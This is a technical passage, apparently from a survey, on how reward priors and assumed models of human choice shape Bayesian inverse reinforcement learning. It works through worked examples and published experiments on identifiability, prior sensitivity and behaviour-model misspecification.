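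Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, reached a similar limit with a different argument, for the case in which a person's change of behaviour is exactly a Bayesian update within a single probability model. Ortega acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. Suppose a forecast of rain raises the commuter's chance of taking the umbrella from 50 to 75 per cent. The change shows that the forecast favours taking it over leaving it by ln 3, or 1.10 nats. But adding the same amount to the reward of both actions would leave these probabilities the same, so her behaviour cannot show whether the forecast was good or bad news for her.

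### Why the prior survives unlimited data

Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, divides the unknowns in such problems into two parts. The data depend only on φ, and λ is whatever else the hypotheses disagree about. On the commuter's grey mornings, φ is the advantage of taking the umbrella, 0.3w − c, where w is the cost of getting wet and c the cost of carrying. If β is known, her choices depend on nothing else, so c can play the part of λ. Bayes' rule then gives

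p(λ | φ, data) = p(data | φ, λ) p(λ | φ) / p(data | φ) = p(λ | φ)

The last step holds because p(data | φ, λ) equals p(data | φ). The agent can learn φ to any precision, but its beliefs about λ given φ remain the same as in the prior.

The agent's overall beliefs about λ can still change. Suppose its designers are sure that neither cost exceeds 10 points, and consider every combination equally likely. The prior mean of c is then 5. Once the agent learns that φ is 0.5, it knows that w = (0.5 + c)/0.3, and since w is at most 10, c is at most 2.5. The values still possible, from 0 to 2.5, form the identified set. The agent's mean for c drops to 1.25 because the prior linked φ and c. Florens and Simoni trace the distinction between this indirect learning and the conditional result to a 1998 paper by Poirier.

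A second team sets the same limits but considers higher carrying costs more likely, in proportion to their size. Its agent ends up with the same interval but a mean of 1.67, and observing more grey mornings will never bring the two teams' means together. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, describe the general pattern: the prior on an unidentified parameter doesn't move the boundary of the identified set, but it affects which values inside the set look likely, even with unlimited data. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, prove that under suitable conditions an agent can learn the set itself from enough data.

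The agent's stated uncertainty can therefore mislead. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) found that in large samples, a Bayesian interval for an unidentified parameter is narrower than a non-Bayesian one, and Liao and Simoni confirm this for a wider class of models. The first team's central 95 per cent interval for c runs from 0.06 to 2.44. R₃, with c = 2.5, will always lie outside it, although it fits the grey mornings perfectly.

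Gustafson gives a real example in which data seem to support an assumption that nobody can test. In an HIV survey of 787 people, 699 tests were negative, 52 were positive and 36 results were missing. Depending on how many of the missing results were positive, between 6.6 and 11.2 per cent of the sample had HIV. One model puts a uniform prior on the share of positives among the missing results, and its posterior for that share is also uniform, whatever the data. Another assumes that infected and uninfected people were equally likely to have a missing result. Gustafson gave the two models equal prior probability, and the survey data raised the second model's probability to 79 per cent.

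The second model's probability increased because only 5 per cent of results were missing. The first model's prior happened to make it likely that about half would be missing, while the second model's prior made every proportion equally likely. The increase is unrelated to the infections among the missing. Even with unlimited data, the second model's probability could never fall below 40 per cent, however false its assumption. A value learner can pick up spurious evidence about goals in the same way if the priors attached to two goals happen to give different probabilities to something observable.

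A prior that favours simplicity can still lead the learner to a wrong conclusion. Jiang and Li (2015), in *On Bayesian Oracle Properties*, consider a quantity whose true value is 0.1, but which the data can place only between −0.1 and 0.3. If one model fixes the quantity at exactly 0 and the prior favours the simplest model that fits, the learner can settle on 0 and stay there. They recommend averaging over all the models that fit instead of selecting one.

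### Three goals and four rooms

Ramachandran and Amir illustrated the problem with a diagram of four states in which one pattern of behaviour fits at least three different goals. In this version, a person moves between rooms 0, 1, 2 and 3 by pressing a red or a blue button. The blue button always leads to room 0. The red button leads to room 1 from any other room. In room 1, it leads back to room 1 with probability 0.4 and to rooms 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each. The person always presses red.

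She may want to be in room 1, 2 or 3, and her goal room is worth 10 points while the others are worth nothing. Under all three hypotheses, red is the best choice in every room, because the blue button only delays her. If she never errs, her behaviour has a probability of 1 under each hypothesis, so an agent that began with probabilities of 1/3 for each goal still has them after a million presses, as does one that began with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

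Occasional mistakes would help the agent distinguish some of these goals. A Boltzmann-rational person errs more often when less is at stake. If she wants room 1, she has less at stake there than elsewhere, whereas if she wants room 2, she has more at stake in room 1, so the agent could eventually tell these goals apart by where she errs. Mistakes would never distinguish wanting room 2 from wanting room 3, because those rooms are mirror images.

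As with the umbrella and the taxi, the prior affects what the agent does only when it has other options. An agent that can only press the buttons in her place should press red under either prior.

The agent is now in a corridor with four doors and may open only one. Three lead to rooms 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth leads to a new room worth 4 points under every hypothesis. The agent with equal probabilities expects 3.3 points from each of the first three doors, so it opens the fourth. The agent with 0.8 on room 1 expects 8 points there, so it opens that door. The first agent scores 4 whichever room the person wanted, while the second scores 10 if she wanted room 1 and nothing otherwise.

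Skalse and colleagues proved that a change of environment can remove every guarantee. If a reward function may depend on the result of an action, as the commuter's depends on whether she gets wet, we can choose any average reward for each action whose consequences have changed, and some reward function will give those averages while fitting all the behaviour in the old environment. Suppose she gains 15.75 points for arriving dry without an umbrella and loses 41.75 for arriving wet. On a morning with a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella is worth −1.5, just as under R₁. On a morning with a 10 per cent chance, it is worth +10, instead of −0.5. Most people would dismiss this reward function as absurd on the basis of a prior.

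### The expert who never listens

The same thing happens when the environment stays the same but the agent knows less than the person it learned from. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues tested this in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) with a variant of a classic puzzle. Gold worth 10 points is behind one of two doors, and a tiger worth −100 is behind the other. Before opening a door, the agent can listen for the tiger as often as it likes, but it loses 1 point each time. The expert already knows where the tiger is, so she goes to the gold without ever listening.

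An agent that lacks her knowledge sees her open the left door half the time and the right door half the time. If it copies these frequencies, its expected return is 0.5 × 10γ − 0.5 × 100γ = −45γ. If hearing is perfect, an agent that listens first earns 10γ − 1. (The two formulas count time steps slightly differently, which hardly matters when γ is near 1.) With γ = 0.99, the returns are about −44.6 and 8.9.

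To decide whether to listen, the agent needs to know the reward for listening. The expert's behaviour sets only an upper limit on that reward. If listening earned her more than 10(1 − γ) points, or 0.1 at γ = 0.99, she would have put off collecting the gold to do it. She behaves the same way whether listening loses her 1 point or 50. Vuorio and colleagues therefore supply the reward for listening through a separate prior, and the agent acts on that prior's mean.

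In their experiments the agent heard correctly only 85 per cent of the time, so it could gain by listening repeatedly. The payoffs determine what an ideal agent would do for each prior mean. The table ignores discounting. A "lead" is how many more times the agent has heard the tiger behind one door than behind the other.

| Prior mean reward for listening | When the agent opens a door | Average number of listens | Chance of gold |
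|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the true value) | At a lead of 3 | 4.2 | 99.5% |
| −5 | At a lead of 2 | 2.7 | 97.0% |
| −20 | After listening once | 1 | 85% |
| −50 | At once | 0 | 50% |

The trained agents followed the same pattern. As the prior mean rose, they listened more and found the gold more often, until the prior made listening worth as much as the gold. Then they listened forever and never opened a door. In a larger version, where the agent moved through a maze that it saw as an image, the agent without this prior began by choosing a door at random. A middle range of prior means produced about as much listening as a hand-written reward function, and means outside that range produced too much or too little.

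So the prior had to be roughly right, though not exact, and no number of demonstrations from this expert could have corrected a wrong one. Vuorio and colleagues also told the agent in advance which states were for exploring, and they acknowledge that this may be hard in more complicated problems.

### A second environment

One reply is that real people act in many situations, and hypotheses that agree in one will disagree in another. Seeing the person once in the corridor with four doors would reveal which room she wanted. The commuter's reward function is almost as easy to recover. Her choices on grey mornings give 0.3w − c = 0.5. If she takes the umbrella 25 per cent of the time when the chance of rain is 10 per cent, then 0.1w − c = −0.5. The two equations have one solution, w = 5 and c = 1, which is R₁.

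Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two people share a reward function but differ in their discount rates, or in how their actions affect the world, their policies together determine it up to an added constant. The two problems must differ enough, in a sense the theorem makes precise. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. If one set of potentials in the first problem and another in the second produce the same change to the reward, the learner cannot detect that change in either. Cao and colleagues report that Amin and Singh earlier obtained a similar result without the exponential choice rule. Their result recovers a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and an added constant, from behaviour in several suitably chosen environments.

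These theorems assume that the learner knows each policy exactly. Small errors can matter a great deal if the environments are similar, because the estimate of w is the difference between the two measured advantages divided by the difference between the two chances of rain. With 100 mornings of each kind, the typical error in w is about 0.7 points when the chances are 30 and 10 per cent, but about 7 points, more than w itself, when they are 30 and 28 per cent. The data now identify w in principle, but the prior will dominate the answer for years.

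The solution also assumes that the two demonstrators want the same things and that the learner knows how they choose. Skalse and colleagues add that real demonstrations are rarely either perfect or Boltzmann-rational, and a learner that doesn't know how a person chooses also can't be sure whether a choice reflects her goals or her irrationality. Combining different kinds of evidence helps only when each kind resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they recommend varying the environment.

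Observing a second expert with different knowledge can also help narrow down the reward function. Suppose the agent in the tiger puzzle could also watch someone who doesn't know where the tiger is, and who always opens a door at a lead of 3. If she is acting optimally, the payoffs imply that her penalty for listening is between about 0.34 and 1.75 points. The prior still determines where in that range the agent's estimate falls, but in this puzzle every penalty in the range leads to the same actions.

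## How much do different reward priors change the result in experiments?

The tiger puzzle of Vuorio and colleagues is unusual because no number of demonstrations could have corrected the prior. Most experiments use few demonstrations, so the prior also influences quantities that more data would determine. When researchers change only the reward prior, the inferred rewards often change a great deal. The agent's behaviour usually changes less, and a more accurate prior doesn't always improve it.

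### The priors in use

Ramachandran and Amir described five priors for Bayesian IRL. In the first four, each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The fifth, the Ising prior, applies to the whole reward function at once.

| Prior | Probability, up to a constant | What the designer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The same for every r between −Rmax and Rmax | Nothing beyond a range |
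| Gaussian | exp(−r² / 2σ²) | Most rewards are near zero and large ones are very rare |
| Laplace | exp(−abs(r) / 2σ) | Most rewards are near zero but a few may be large |
| Beta | 1 / √((r/Rmax)(1 − r/Rmax)) for r between 0 and Rmax | Rewards are mostly very low or very high |
| Ising | exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)), where the first sum runs over neighbouring states | Neighbouring states have related rewards |

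The Gaussian and Laplace priors both favour small rewards, but the Gaussian penalises large ones more heavily. Suppose a person's behaviour fits equally well with one treasure worth 10 points and with ten coins worth 1 point each, and σ is 5. Under the Gaussian prior, the ten coins are about six times as probable as the treasure, because the penalty grows with the square of each reward. Under the Laplace prior, the two are equally probable. A designer who expects a few important states among many that hardly matter would therefore do better with the Laplace prior.

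Ramachandran and Amir recommend the Beta prior for planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and most others have low ones. But their formula is symmetric, with about 20 per cent of the probability in each of the top and bottom tenths of the reward range. A designer who expects only a few goals would need a version weighted toward low rewards.

The uniform prior is a common default. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) mentions Gaussian and Beta priors as alternatives but assumes a uniform one. The uniform prior is also convenient because it let Ramachandran and Amir prove that their sampling algorithm approximates the posterior in a manageable number of steps.

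*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes rewards that can depend on earlier events, which a small machine tracks by changing its internal state. After early experiments with a uniform prior, the researchers found it useful to favour machines in which most transitions carry no reward and leave the internal state unchanged. If a designer expects 90 per cent of transitions to carry no reward, and only one other reward is possible, each additional rewarded transition divides a machine's prior probability by nine.

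### Priors that nobody chose

A designer can use a prior without knowing it. In 2011 Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that several non-Bayesian IRL methods actually return a MAP estimate, the highest point of a posterior. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule shows why:

log posterior = log likelihood + log prior + constant

Many non-Bayesian methods choose the reward function that maximises fit to the behaviour minus a penalty for large rewards. The fit corresponds to the log likelihood and the penalty to the negative log prior. A penalty on squared rewards is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, a penalty on absolute rewards to a Laplace prior, and no penalty to a uniform prior.

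Under Choi and Kim's theorem, maximum-entropy IRL, a method that matches the expert's policy directly, and Ng and Russell's method for learning from sampled behaviour all have an implicit uniform prior. A slightly simplified form of maximum margin planning, which looks for rewards that make the expert's behaviour clearly better than every alternative, has a Gaussian prior. Ramachandran and Amir had already proved that another of Ng and Russell's algorithms, which needs the expert's complete optimal policy, is equivalent to MAP estimation with a Laplace prior. The likelihood in Choi and Kim's theorem is whatever measure of fit the method uses, so it need not be a realistic model of how people choose.

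Hidden priors complicate comparisons between methods. Ramachandran and Amir tested their learner on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, drawing the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution but giving the learner a uniform prior. Despite the wrong prior, it recovered both rewards and policies much better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. But the methods differ in both their priors and how they summarise the posterior, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

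### Neighbouring rewards in a dungeon

The Ising prior comes from physics, where it describes magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Ramachandran and Amir tried it on adventure games in which an agent looks for treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact.

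Most facts make no difference to most rewards, so neighbouring states, which differ in one fact, should have similar rewards. For example, picking up the treasure is worth the same whether or not the door is locked. Suppose each reward is either 1 or −1, with J = −0.5 and H = 0. Two neighbours considered on their own are then about 2.7 (e) times as likely to have equal rewards as opposite ones. With ten facts, every state has ten neighbours, so evidence about one state is also evidence about many that the learner has never seen the expert visit.

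Ramachandran and Amir tested different priors on games they made by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The Ising prior produced significantly smaller errors in the inferred rewards than the uniform or Gaussian priors. This is good evidence that knowing the structure of a problem helps, because the true rewards came from the games and not from the prior being tested. However, the test measured only the error in the rewards, not how well an agent using them would have played.

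### What the correct prior improves

Choi and Kim ran the opposite kind of test, in which one of the priors was exactly right. They divided grids of 24 × 24 or 32 × 32 cells into regions and gave each region a weight, the reward for being there, drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The expert chose its moves optimally, but 30 per cent of them failed and went in a random direction. The learner saw ten journeys of 50 steps each.

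They then measured weight error and value loss. Weight error is the straight-line distance between the true and inferred weights. Value loss is how much less true reward the learner's policy earns than the expert's. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with a uniform prior to the result with the correct Gaussian prior, both with the Boltzmann likelihood. The second column, which is not from the paper, gives the approximate error of a learner that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero, assuming the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.1.

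| Number of weights | Error of answering zero | Weight error, posterior mean | Weight error, MAP | Value loss, posterior mean | Value loss, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.6 | 3.27 → 0.86 | 4.45 → 0.83 | 1.38 → 2.21 | 0.13 → 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 3.78 → 0.98 | 5.68 → 0.94 | 0.35 → 0.50 | 1.63 → 0.41 |
| 144 | 1.2 | 5.67 → 1.36 | 8.46 → 1.30 | 0.80 → 0.54 | 0.57 → 0.45 |
| 256 | 1.6 | 7.89 → 1.71 | 10.50 → 1.62 | 2.24 → 0.90 | 1.34 → 0.77 |
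| 576 | 2.4 | not reported | 13.87 → 2.40 | not reported | 1.06 → 0.40 |
| 1,024 | 3.2 | not reported | 18.21 → 3.17 | not reported | 2.17 → 0.87 |

The correct prior cut the weight error of the posterior mean by about three quarters in every grid, and that of the MAP estimate by more than four fifths. It reduced value loss less consistently. With the posterior mean, value loss fell in two grids and rose in the other two. With the MAP estimate, it fell in five out of six. Choi and Kim also tried the MAP estimate with two other likelihoods, and across all three likelihoods the correct prior reduced value loss in 16 of 18 comparisons. They give no error bars for these figures, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

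Most of the improvement in weight error seems to come from making the weights smaller. Guessing zero for every weight misses each one by about 0.1, so with d weights the total error is about √(d × 0.1²) = 0.1√d. The MAP estimate with the correct prior has almost exactly this error with 576 or 1,024 weights, and a larger error than this with 36.

This comparison depends on whether the 0.1 is a variance or a standard deviation. If it is the variance, as the paper says, the standard deviation would be 0.32, and guessing zero for every weight would give an error of about 1.9 with 36 weights and 7.6 with 576. The learner would then have eliminated 90 per cent of the squared error in 576 separate weights after watching only 500 moves. Maximum margin planning would have done equally well, with a weight error of 2.38, even though its policies had the worst or second-worst value loss in every grid.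 It seems more likely that 0.1 is the standard deviation and that both methods returned weights close to zero.

The uniform prior did so badly on weight error because it favors large weights. If it covers the range from −1 to 1, the probability that all 36 weights lie between −0.3 and 0.3 is about 10⁻¹⁹, compared with about 0.9 under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.1. The likelihood also favors large weights, because larger rewards make an expert who never errs more probable under the Boltzmann model. If the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the vector they form has a length of about 0.6. The posterior mean under the uniform prior missed that vector by 3.27, so its own length must have been at least 2.67, more than four times the true length.

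Multiplying all the weights by four doesn't change the best policy, so a learner can get their overall size badly wrong and still behave well. Setting every weight to zero gives a small weight error, but leaves the agent no reason to prefer any action. With 576 weights, the MAP estimate and maximum margin planning had almost the same weight error, but their value losses were 0.40 and 13.72. The losses differed because of how well each method got the relative sizes of the weights right. The correct prior also appears to have helped get the relative sizes right when there were many weights, but much less than you would expect from the weight errors.

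### The mean or the peak

A prior's effect also depends on how the learner summarises the posterior. Choi and Kim used an example with five states in a row, s₁ to s₅, to argue for the MAP estimate over the posterior mean. Action a₁ moves the agent one state right with probability 0.6 and one state left with probability 0.4. Action a₂ always leads to s₁. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 0.1 in s₁, 1 in s₅ and zero in between, so a₁ is the best action in every state.

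Choi and Kim compared two priors for a learner that had seen the expert choose a₁ in every state. The learner was given the three middle rewards and a range of 0 to 1 for the other two. Under Gaussian priors centred on the true rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy for the posterior mean chose a₂ in s₁. Under a uniform prior, it chose a₂ in both s₁ and s₂. The MAP estimate led to the right action in every state under either prior.

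If a move off either end of the row leaves the agent where it is, the mistake in s₁ more than halves its total reward. An agent that chooses a₂ in s₁ stays there forever and earns 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 in total, whereas always choosing a₁ would earn it about 2.14 from the same starting point.

Which actions are best depends only on the ratio of the reward in s₁ to the reward in s₅, and the true ratio is 0.1. Action a₁ is best in every state when the ratio is below about 0.26. Above that, a₂ is better in s₁. Above 0.32 it is also better in s₂, and above 0.6 it is better in every state. The posterior mean must therefore have had a ratio between 0.26 and 0.32 with the Gaussian priors, and a higher one with the uniform prior.

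The Gaussian priors in this example are less accurate than they look. Choi and Kim say that the prior mean is the true reward. But restricting such wide distributions to the range from 0 to 1 moves the mean from 0.1 to 0.47 for s₁ and from 1 to 0.54 for s₅, close to the uniform prior's means of 0.5. The example therefore doesn't show that the posterior mean goes wrong when the prior mean is right.

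The uniform prior is again far from neutral. It gives 70 per cent probability to ratios above 0.6, where always choosing a₂ is best, and only 13 per cent to ratios where always choosing a₁ is best. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, proved that a uniform prior over rewards can make some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen anything. Instead of limiting the rewards, they limit how valuable states can be and how much better one action can be than another. In their version for experts who always act optimally, every policy that picks one action in each state is equally likely.

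Ramachandran and Amir's theorem favours the posterior mean, whose optimal policy has the smallest expected loss. The proof is short. For any fixed policy π, the total reward that the agent can expect is a weighted sum of the rewards in the different states, where the weights depend on how often and how soon the agent visits them. An average of such sums is the same sum applied to the average reward:

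E[V(π, R)] = V(π, E[R])

Maximising the right side therefore maximises the left. The MAP estimate has no such guarantee.

This is consistent with the five-state example because Choi and Kim judge the policy by one true reward, while Ramachandran and Amir judge it by every reward the agent still thinks possible. An agent that believes the reward in s₁ may well be large does better on average by staying there, although it does worse if the reward is only 0.1.

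Bajgar and colleagues tested learners on 100 random grids of 64 cells and scored policies both under the true reward and averaged over the learner's posterior. The learners had the correct prior and the correct β, but saw only five demonstrations of five steps. Scores were scaled so that, under the true reward, a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100. The policy based on an accurately sampled posterior mean scored 75 under the true reward and 112 averaged over the posterior. The truly best policy scored only 64 averaged over the posterior, because it did not avoid cells the learner had little information about, some of which might be harmful according to the posterior.

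In Choi and Kim's experiment with 36 weights, the posterior mean had a value loss of 2.21 with the correct prior, compared with 0.16 for the MAP estimate. If the prior and the behaviour model are both right, an exact posterior mean can't do worse on average. The sampling algorithm took much longer to converge than the search for the MAP estimate, so perhaps it had not finished. The expert also never made the mistakes that the Boltzmann model predicts, and Choi and Kim averaged over only ten sets of data. They describe the MAP estimate as consistently better on both value loss and weight error, but their table supports this only for the Gaussian prior. With the uniform prior, the MAP estimate had the larger weight error in all four grids where they tried both.

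The posterior mean's problem in the five-state example should also disappear as the evidence grows. If several reward functions all make a₁ the best action, so does their average. A learner that started from the uniform prior and ruled out every reward function that doesn't make a₁ best would have a mean reward of about 0.09 for s₁ and 0.67 for s₅, which leads to the right action everywhere. The Boltzmann model never rules those functions out completely, but each further demonstration of a₁ makes them less probable. Lazzati and Metelli proved a more general result for their own priors. If the learner knows the expert's policy exactly and has the right behaviour model, a policy that is optimal for the mean reward is also optimal for the true reward in the same environment.

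When data are limited, a small difference between the posterior mean and the MAP estimate can change behaviour a lot. Choi and Kim simulated a racing driver whose true weights were 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for each step at high speed. With the same prior and data, the posterior mean put these weights at 0.96 and 0.32, and the MAP estimate put them at 1.00 and 0.29. The driver took about 20 steps to finish. The agent that used the MAP estimate took 25, and the one that used the posterior mean took 33 because it spent longer driving fast around the track.

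### Overcoming a confident prior

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), seventeen participants, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi that earned them $6 for each passenger and lost them $1 for each roadblock it hit and $5 for each parked car. A neural network learned to guess from their faces which of these events had just happened. The learner then used these guesses to infer how the participants ranked the three events.

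The researchers tried six priors over the possible rankings, and the learner found the correct ranking with four of them. The hardest prior to overcome gave a probability of 0.9 to a ranking that put passengers first but swapped the roadblock and the parked car. The researchers concluded that the inference was sensitive to the prior and recommended a uniform prior unless there is a good reason to use another.

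A confident prior is most harmful when the favoured hypothesis is almost right, because evidence then corrects it more slowly. Three events have six possible rankings. If one wrong ranking has a prior probability of 0.9 and the other five share the rest equally, the correct ranking starts at 0.02. The favoured ranking is then 45 times as probable as the correct one, so the learner needs 3.8 nats of evidence to reach even odds, whichever wrong ranking the designer favoured. If each reaction provides 0.5 nats against the reversed ranking, about eight reactions are enough. If each provides only 0.05 nats against the ranking with the swapped penalties, the learner needs about 76. These rates are illustrative, but the participants did react similarly to the two kinds of collision.

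### Too tight and too loose

Recent papers seldom vary the reward prior in this way. Bajgar and colleagues, for example, used the correct prior in their gridworld experiments and varied how rational they assumed the expert to be. For two Atari games, they designed the prior by hand to suit what each game looks like on screen.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) is an exception. Its learner watches several players and infers what each one wants and how much each cares about the others. A player's effective reward is its own reward plus its altruism level times the average reward of the other players. A player with a negative altruism level wants to harm the others.

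Villin and Dimitrakakis tested two inference methods on random three-player games with 343 states, varying the width of a Gaussian reward prior. Both methods performed poorly when the prior was too narrow or too wide. With an almost uniform reward prior, the estimates of the players' own rewards were no better than random guesses. The prior on β made little difference, and the reward estimates remained accurate even when it was completely uniform.

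It would be a mistake to conclude that a uniform prior over rewards ruins the inference, because the Gaussian prior doesn't apply to the rewards directly. It applies to a parameter ψ, which an S-shaped function converts into a reward between 0 and 1:

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−ψ))

The learner keeps ψ between −9 and 9. If every value of ψ is equally likely, about three quarters of the rewards fall within 0.1 of either 0 or 1. The "almost uniform" prior is therefore closer to Ramachandran and Amir's Beta prior than to a uniform one. Every true reward in the study's random games is either 0 or 1, so this prior should have suited them fairly well.

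The failure may have more to do with computation. Both methods explore the posterior by taking many small, partly random steps towards more probable rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis say a Gaussian prior gives the posterior a shape on which this procedure converges quickly, and they link the poor results of weak priors to the absence of that shape. The experiment can't separate the prior's effect on the true posterior from its effect on the algorithm.

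Better evidence made the inferences much more accurate. In games with 512 states, Villin and Dimitrakakis let the learner watch the players in four different groups instead of one, while keeping the total number of demonstrations the same. With their best method, the error in the inferred altruism levels fell from 0.352 to 0.024, where random guessing has an error of 1.

Bajgar and colleagues found that the choice of algorithm can also determine how closely the posterior follows the prior. They tested AVRIL, a fast approximate method for Bayesian IRL, on a grid of nine cells. AVRIL has a setting that controls how closely the inferred rewards must agree with the estimated values of actions. With this setting at 0.1, the posterior was essentially the same as the prior. Raising it to 0.5, with the same prior and the same five demonstrations, left almost no uncertainty about eight of the nine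 rewards.

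## Does a wrong assumption about how people choose matter more than a wrong reward prior?

In most of those experiments the demonstrator was a program, so the researchers could give the learner a fairly accurate model of how the program chose. Nobody has such a model of real people. A designer who still picks one behaviour model is in effect using a prior that gives that model probability 1 and every other model probability 0. The learner then has to explain everything a person does, including habits and oversights, as something the person wants.

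### A short-sighted lunch

The commuter can have lunch at a kiosk one minute away, which is worth 1 point to her, or at a restaurant five minutes away, which is worth 4. Walking doesn't lower either value, but she plans only three minutes ahead, so she chooses as if the restaurant were worth 0. With β = 2, she goes to the kiosk 88 per cent of the time.

Suppose a learner that assumes unlimited foresight compares the true hypothesis, that the restaurant is worth 4 to her, with the false hypothesis that it is worth 0. It calculates that she would eat at the kiosk 0.25 per cent of the time under the true hypothesis and 88 per cent under the false one. Each lunch at the kiosk therefore adds ln(0.881 / 0.0025) = 5.9 nats in favour of the false hypothesis, and each lunch at the restaurant subtracts 2.1. The average gain for the false hypothesis is 4.9 nats a day, so a learner that starts out a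 million to one in favour of the truth reaches even odds after about three lunches.

If the learner accounts for her short-sightedness, both hypotheses predict the same behaviour. Observing these lunches therefore leaves its prior unchanged, whether that prior is good or bad.

On some days a meeting leaves her two minutes from both places. She then takes the restaurant into account and chooses it 99.75 per cent of the time. Each such day adds an average of 2.1 nats of evidence for the truth under either behaviour model. The learner with the right behaviour model can now recover from a bad prior. If the prior odds are a thousand to one against the truth, it needs three or four meeting days. The learner with the wrong model gains 2.1 nats on a meeting day but loses 4.9 on an ordinary one, so it becomes certain of the falsehood unless meeting days outnumber ordinary days by more than 2.3 to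 1.

Giving short sight a small prior weight fixes this. Suppose the designers assign a 1 per cent prior probability to short sight and a 99 per cent prior probability to the restaurant being worth 4. After many ordinary lunches, the learner is split almost evenly between a far-sighted person who doesn't want the restaurant and a short-sighted one who does. Observations on meeting days then lead it to the correct explanation.

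*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar case on a small grid, where a person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the nearer of two rewards. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes simulated drivers with limited attention. It lets a standard learner add a bonus for driving over patches of ice, to give the learner a chance of matching the drivers' behaviour.

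Cao and colleagues proved that almost any policy has a reward function that explains it, so a model can fit a person's behaviour well even if it is wrong about how they choose. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the reward inferred with such a model may not be the person's own.

### Errors that a model can absorb

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out exactly which errors in a behaviour model do little harm. They treat a behaviour model as a function from reward functions to policies. The learner assumes the function f, while the person really follows g. If the person's reward function is R, the learner observes the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function that f maps to the same policy. They call f ε-robust to g if four conditions hold:

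1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is also at most ε, so the learner would do well if its model were right.
3. The person never follows a policy that f cannot produce.
4. f and g are not the same function.

The STARC distance compares how two reward functions rank policies. It replaces each function with the smallest version that differs from it only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. It then scales both versions to length 1 and halves the straight-line distance between them. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are close to 0.5. A small distance also limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the wrong function.

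For the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate proved that f is ε-robust to a different model g if and only if

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R,

where t is some transformation that moves no reward function by more than ε. The person must always act as the model would predict for someone with slightly different wishes. The short-sighted commuter fails this test. On ordinary days she acts as a far-sighted person would if the restaurant were worth 0, and with only two options this reverses the order, which puts the two reward functions at distance 1.

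Any error in β passes the test because it only rescales the rewards, and the distance ignores scale. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a wrong β the same way and gives a positive result under a similar condition. If the expert acts in every environment as the model would predict for a nearby reward, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does.

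A learner that assumes perfect choice has no such guarantee for small ε, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. Two reward functions can share a best policy and still rank the other policies differently, which breaks the second condition.

### Small departures, large errors

A model can be nearly right about how everyone behaves and still be badly wrong about what they want. Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous behaviour model, including Boltzmann rationality, rules this out. Suppose the commuter prefers tea to coffee by 0.001 points and β is 1. The model predicts that she will choose tea 50.025 per cent of the time. If she actually chooses it 49.975 per cent of the time, the learner concludes that she prefers coffee. This reverses her true ranking, so the inferred reward is at the largest possible distance from the true one.

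This case is less alarming than it sounds, because the mistake loses her only a thousandth of a point per cup. But excluding very small reward functions doesn't restore the guarantee, because a reward function can be large overall even when the parts that affect choices are tiny.

More surprisingly, Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee for any ε below 0.5. Suppose the café on the commuter's way to work has a potential of 200 instead of 5, so that she gains 180 points for entering it and loses 190 on the leg from there to the office. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 cannot tell this reward function from the plain one. But if her real discount factor is 0.89, the café route is worth 180 − 0.89 × 190 = 10.9 under the strange reward function and 8.9 under the plain one, compared with 10 for the direct route. She would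 therefore stop at the café under the strange reward function and go straight to work under the plain one.

The same holds for errors about how actions affect the world. Suppose that on a slippery grid, a step to the right is equally likely to end straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. A reward function that gives 1 for each of these moves has the same average reward as one that gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. On a grid that isn't slippery, every step is straight, so a step to the right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

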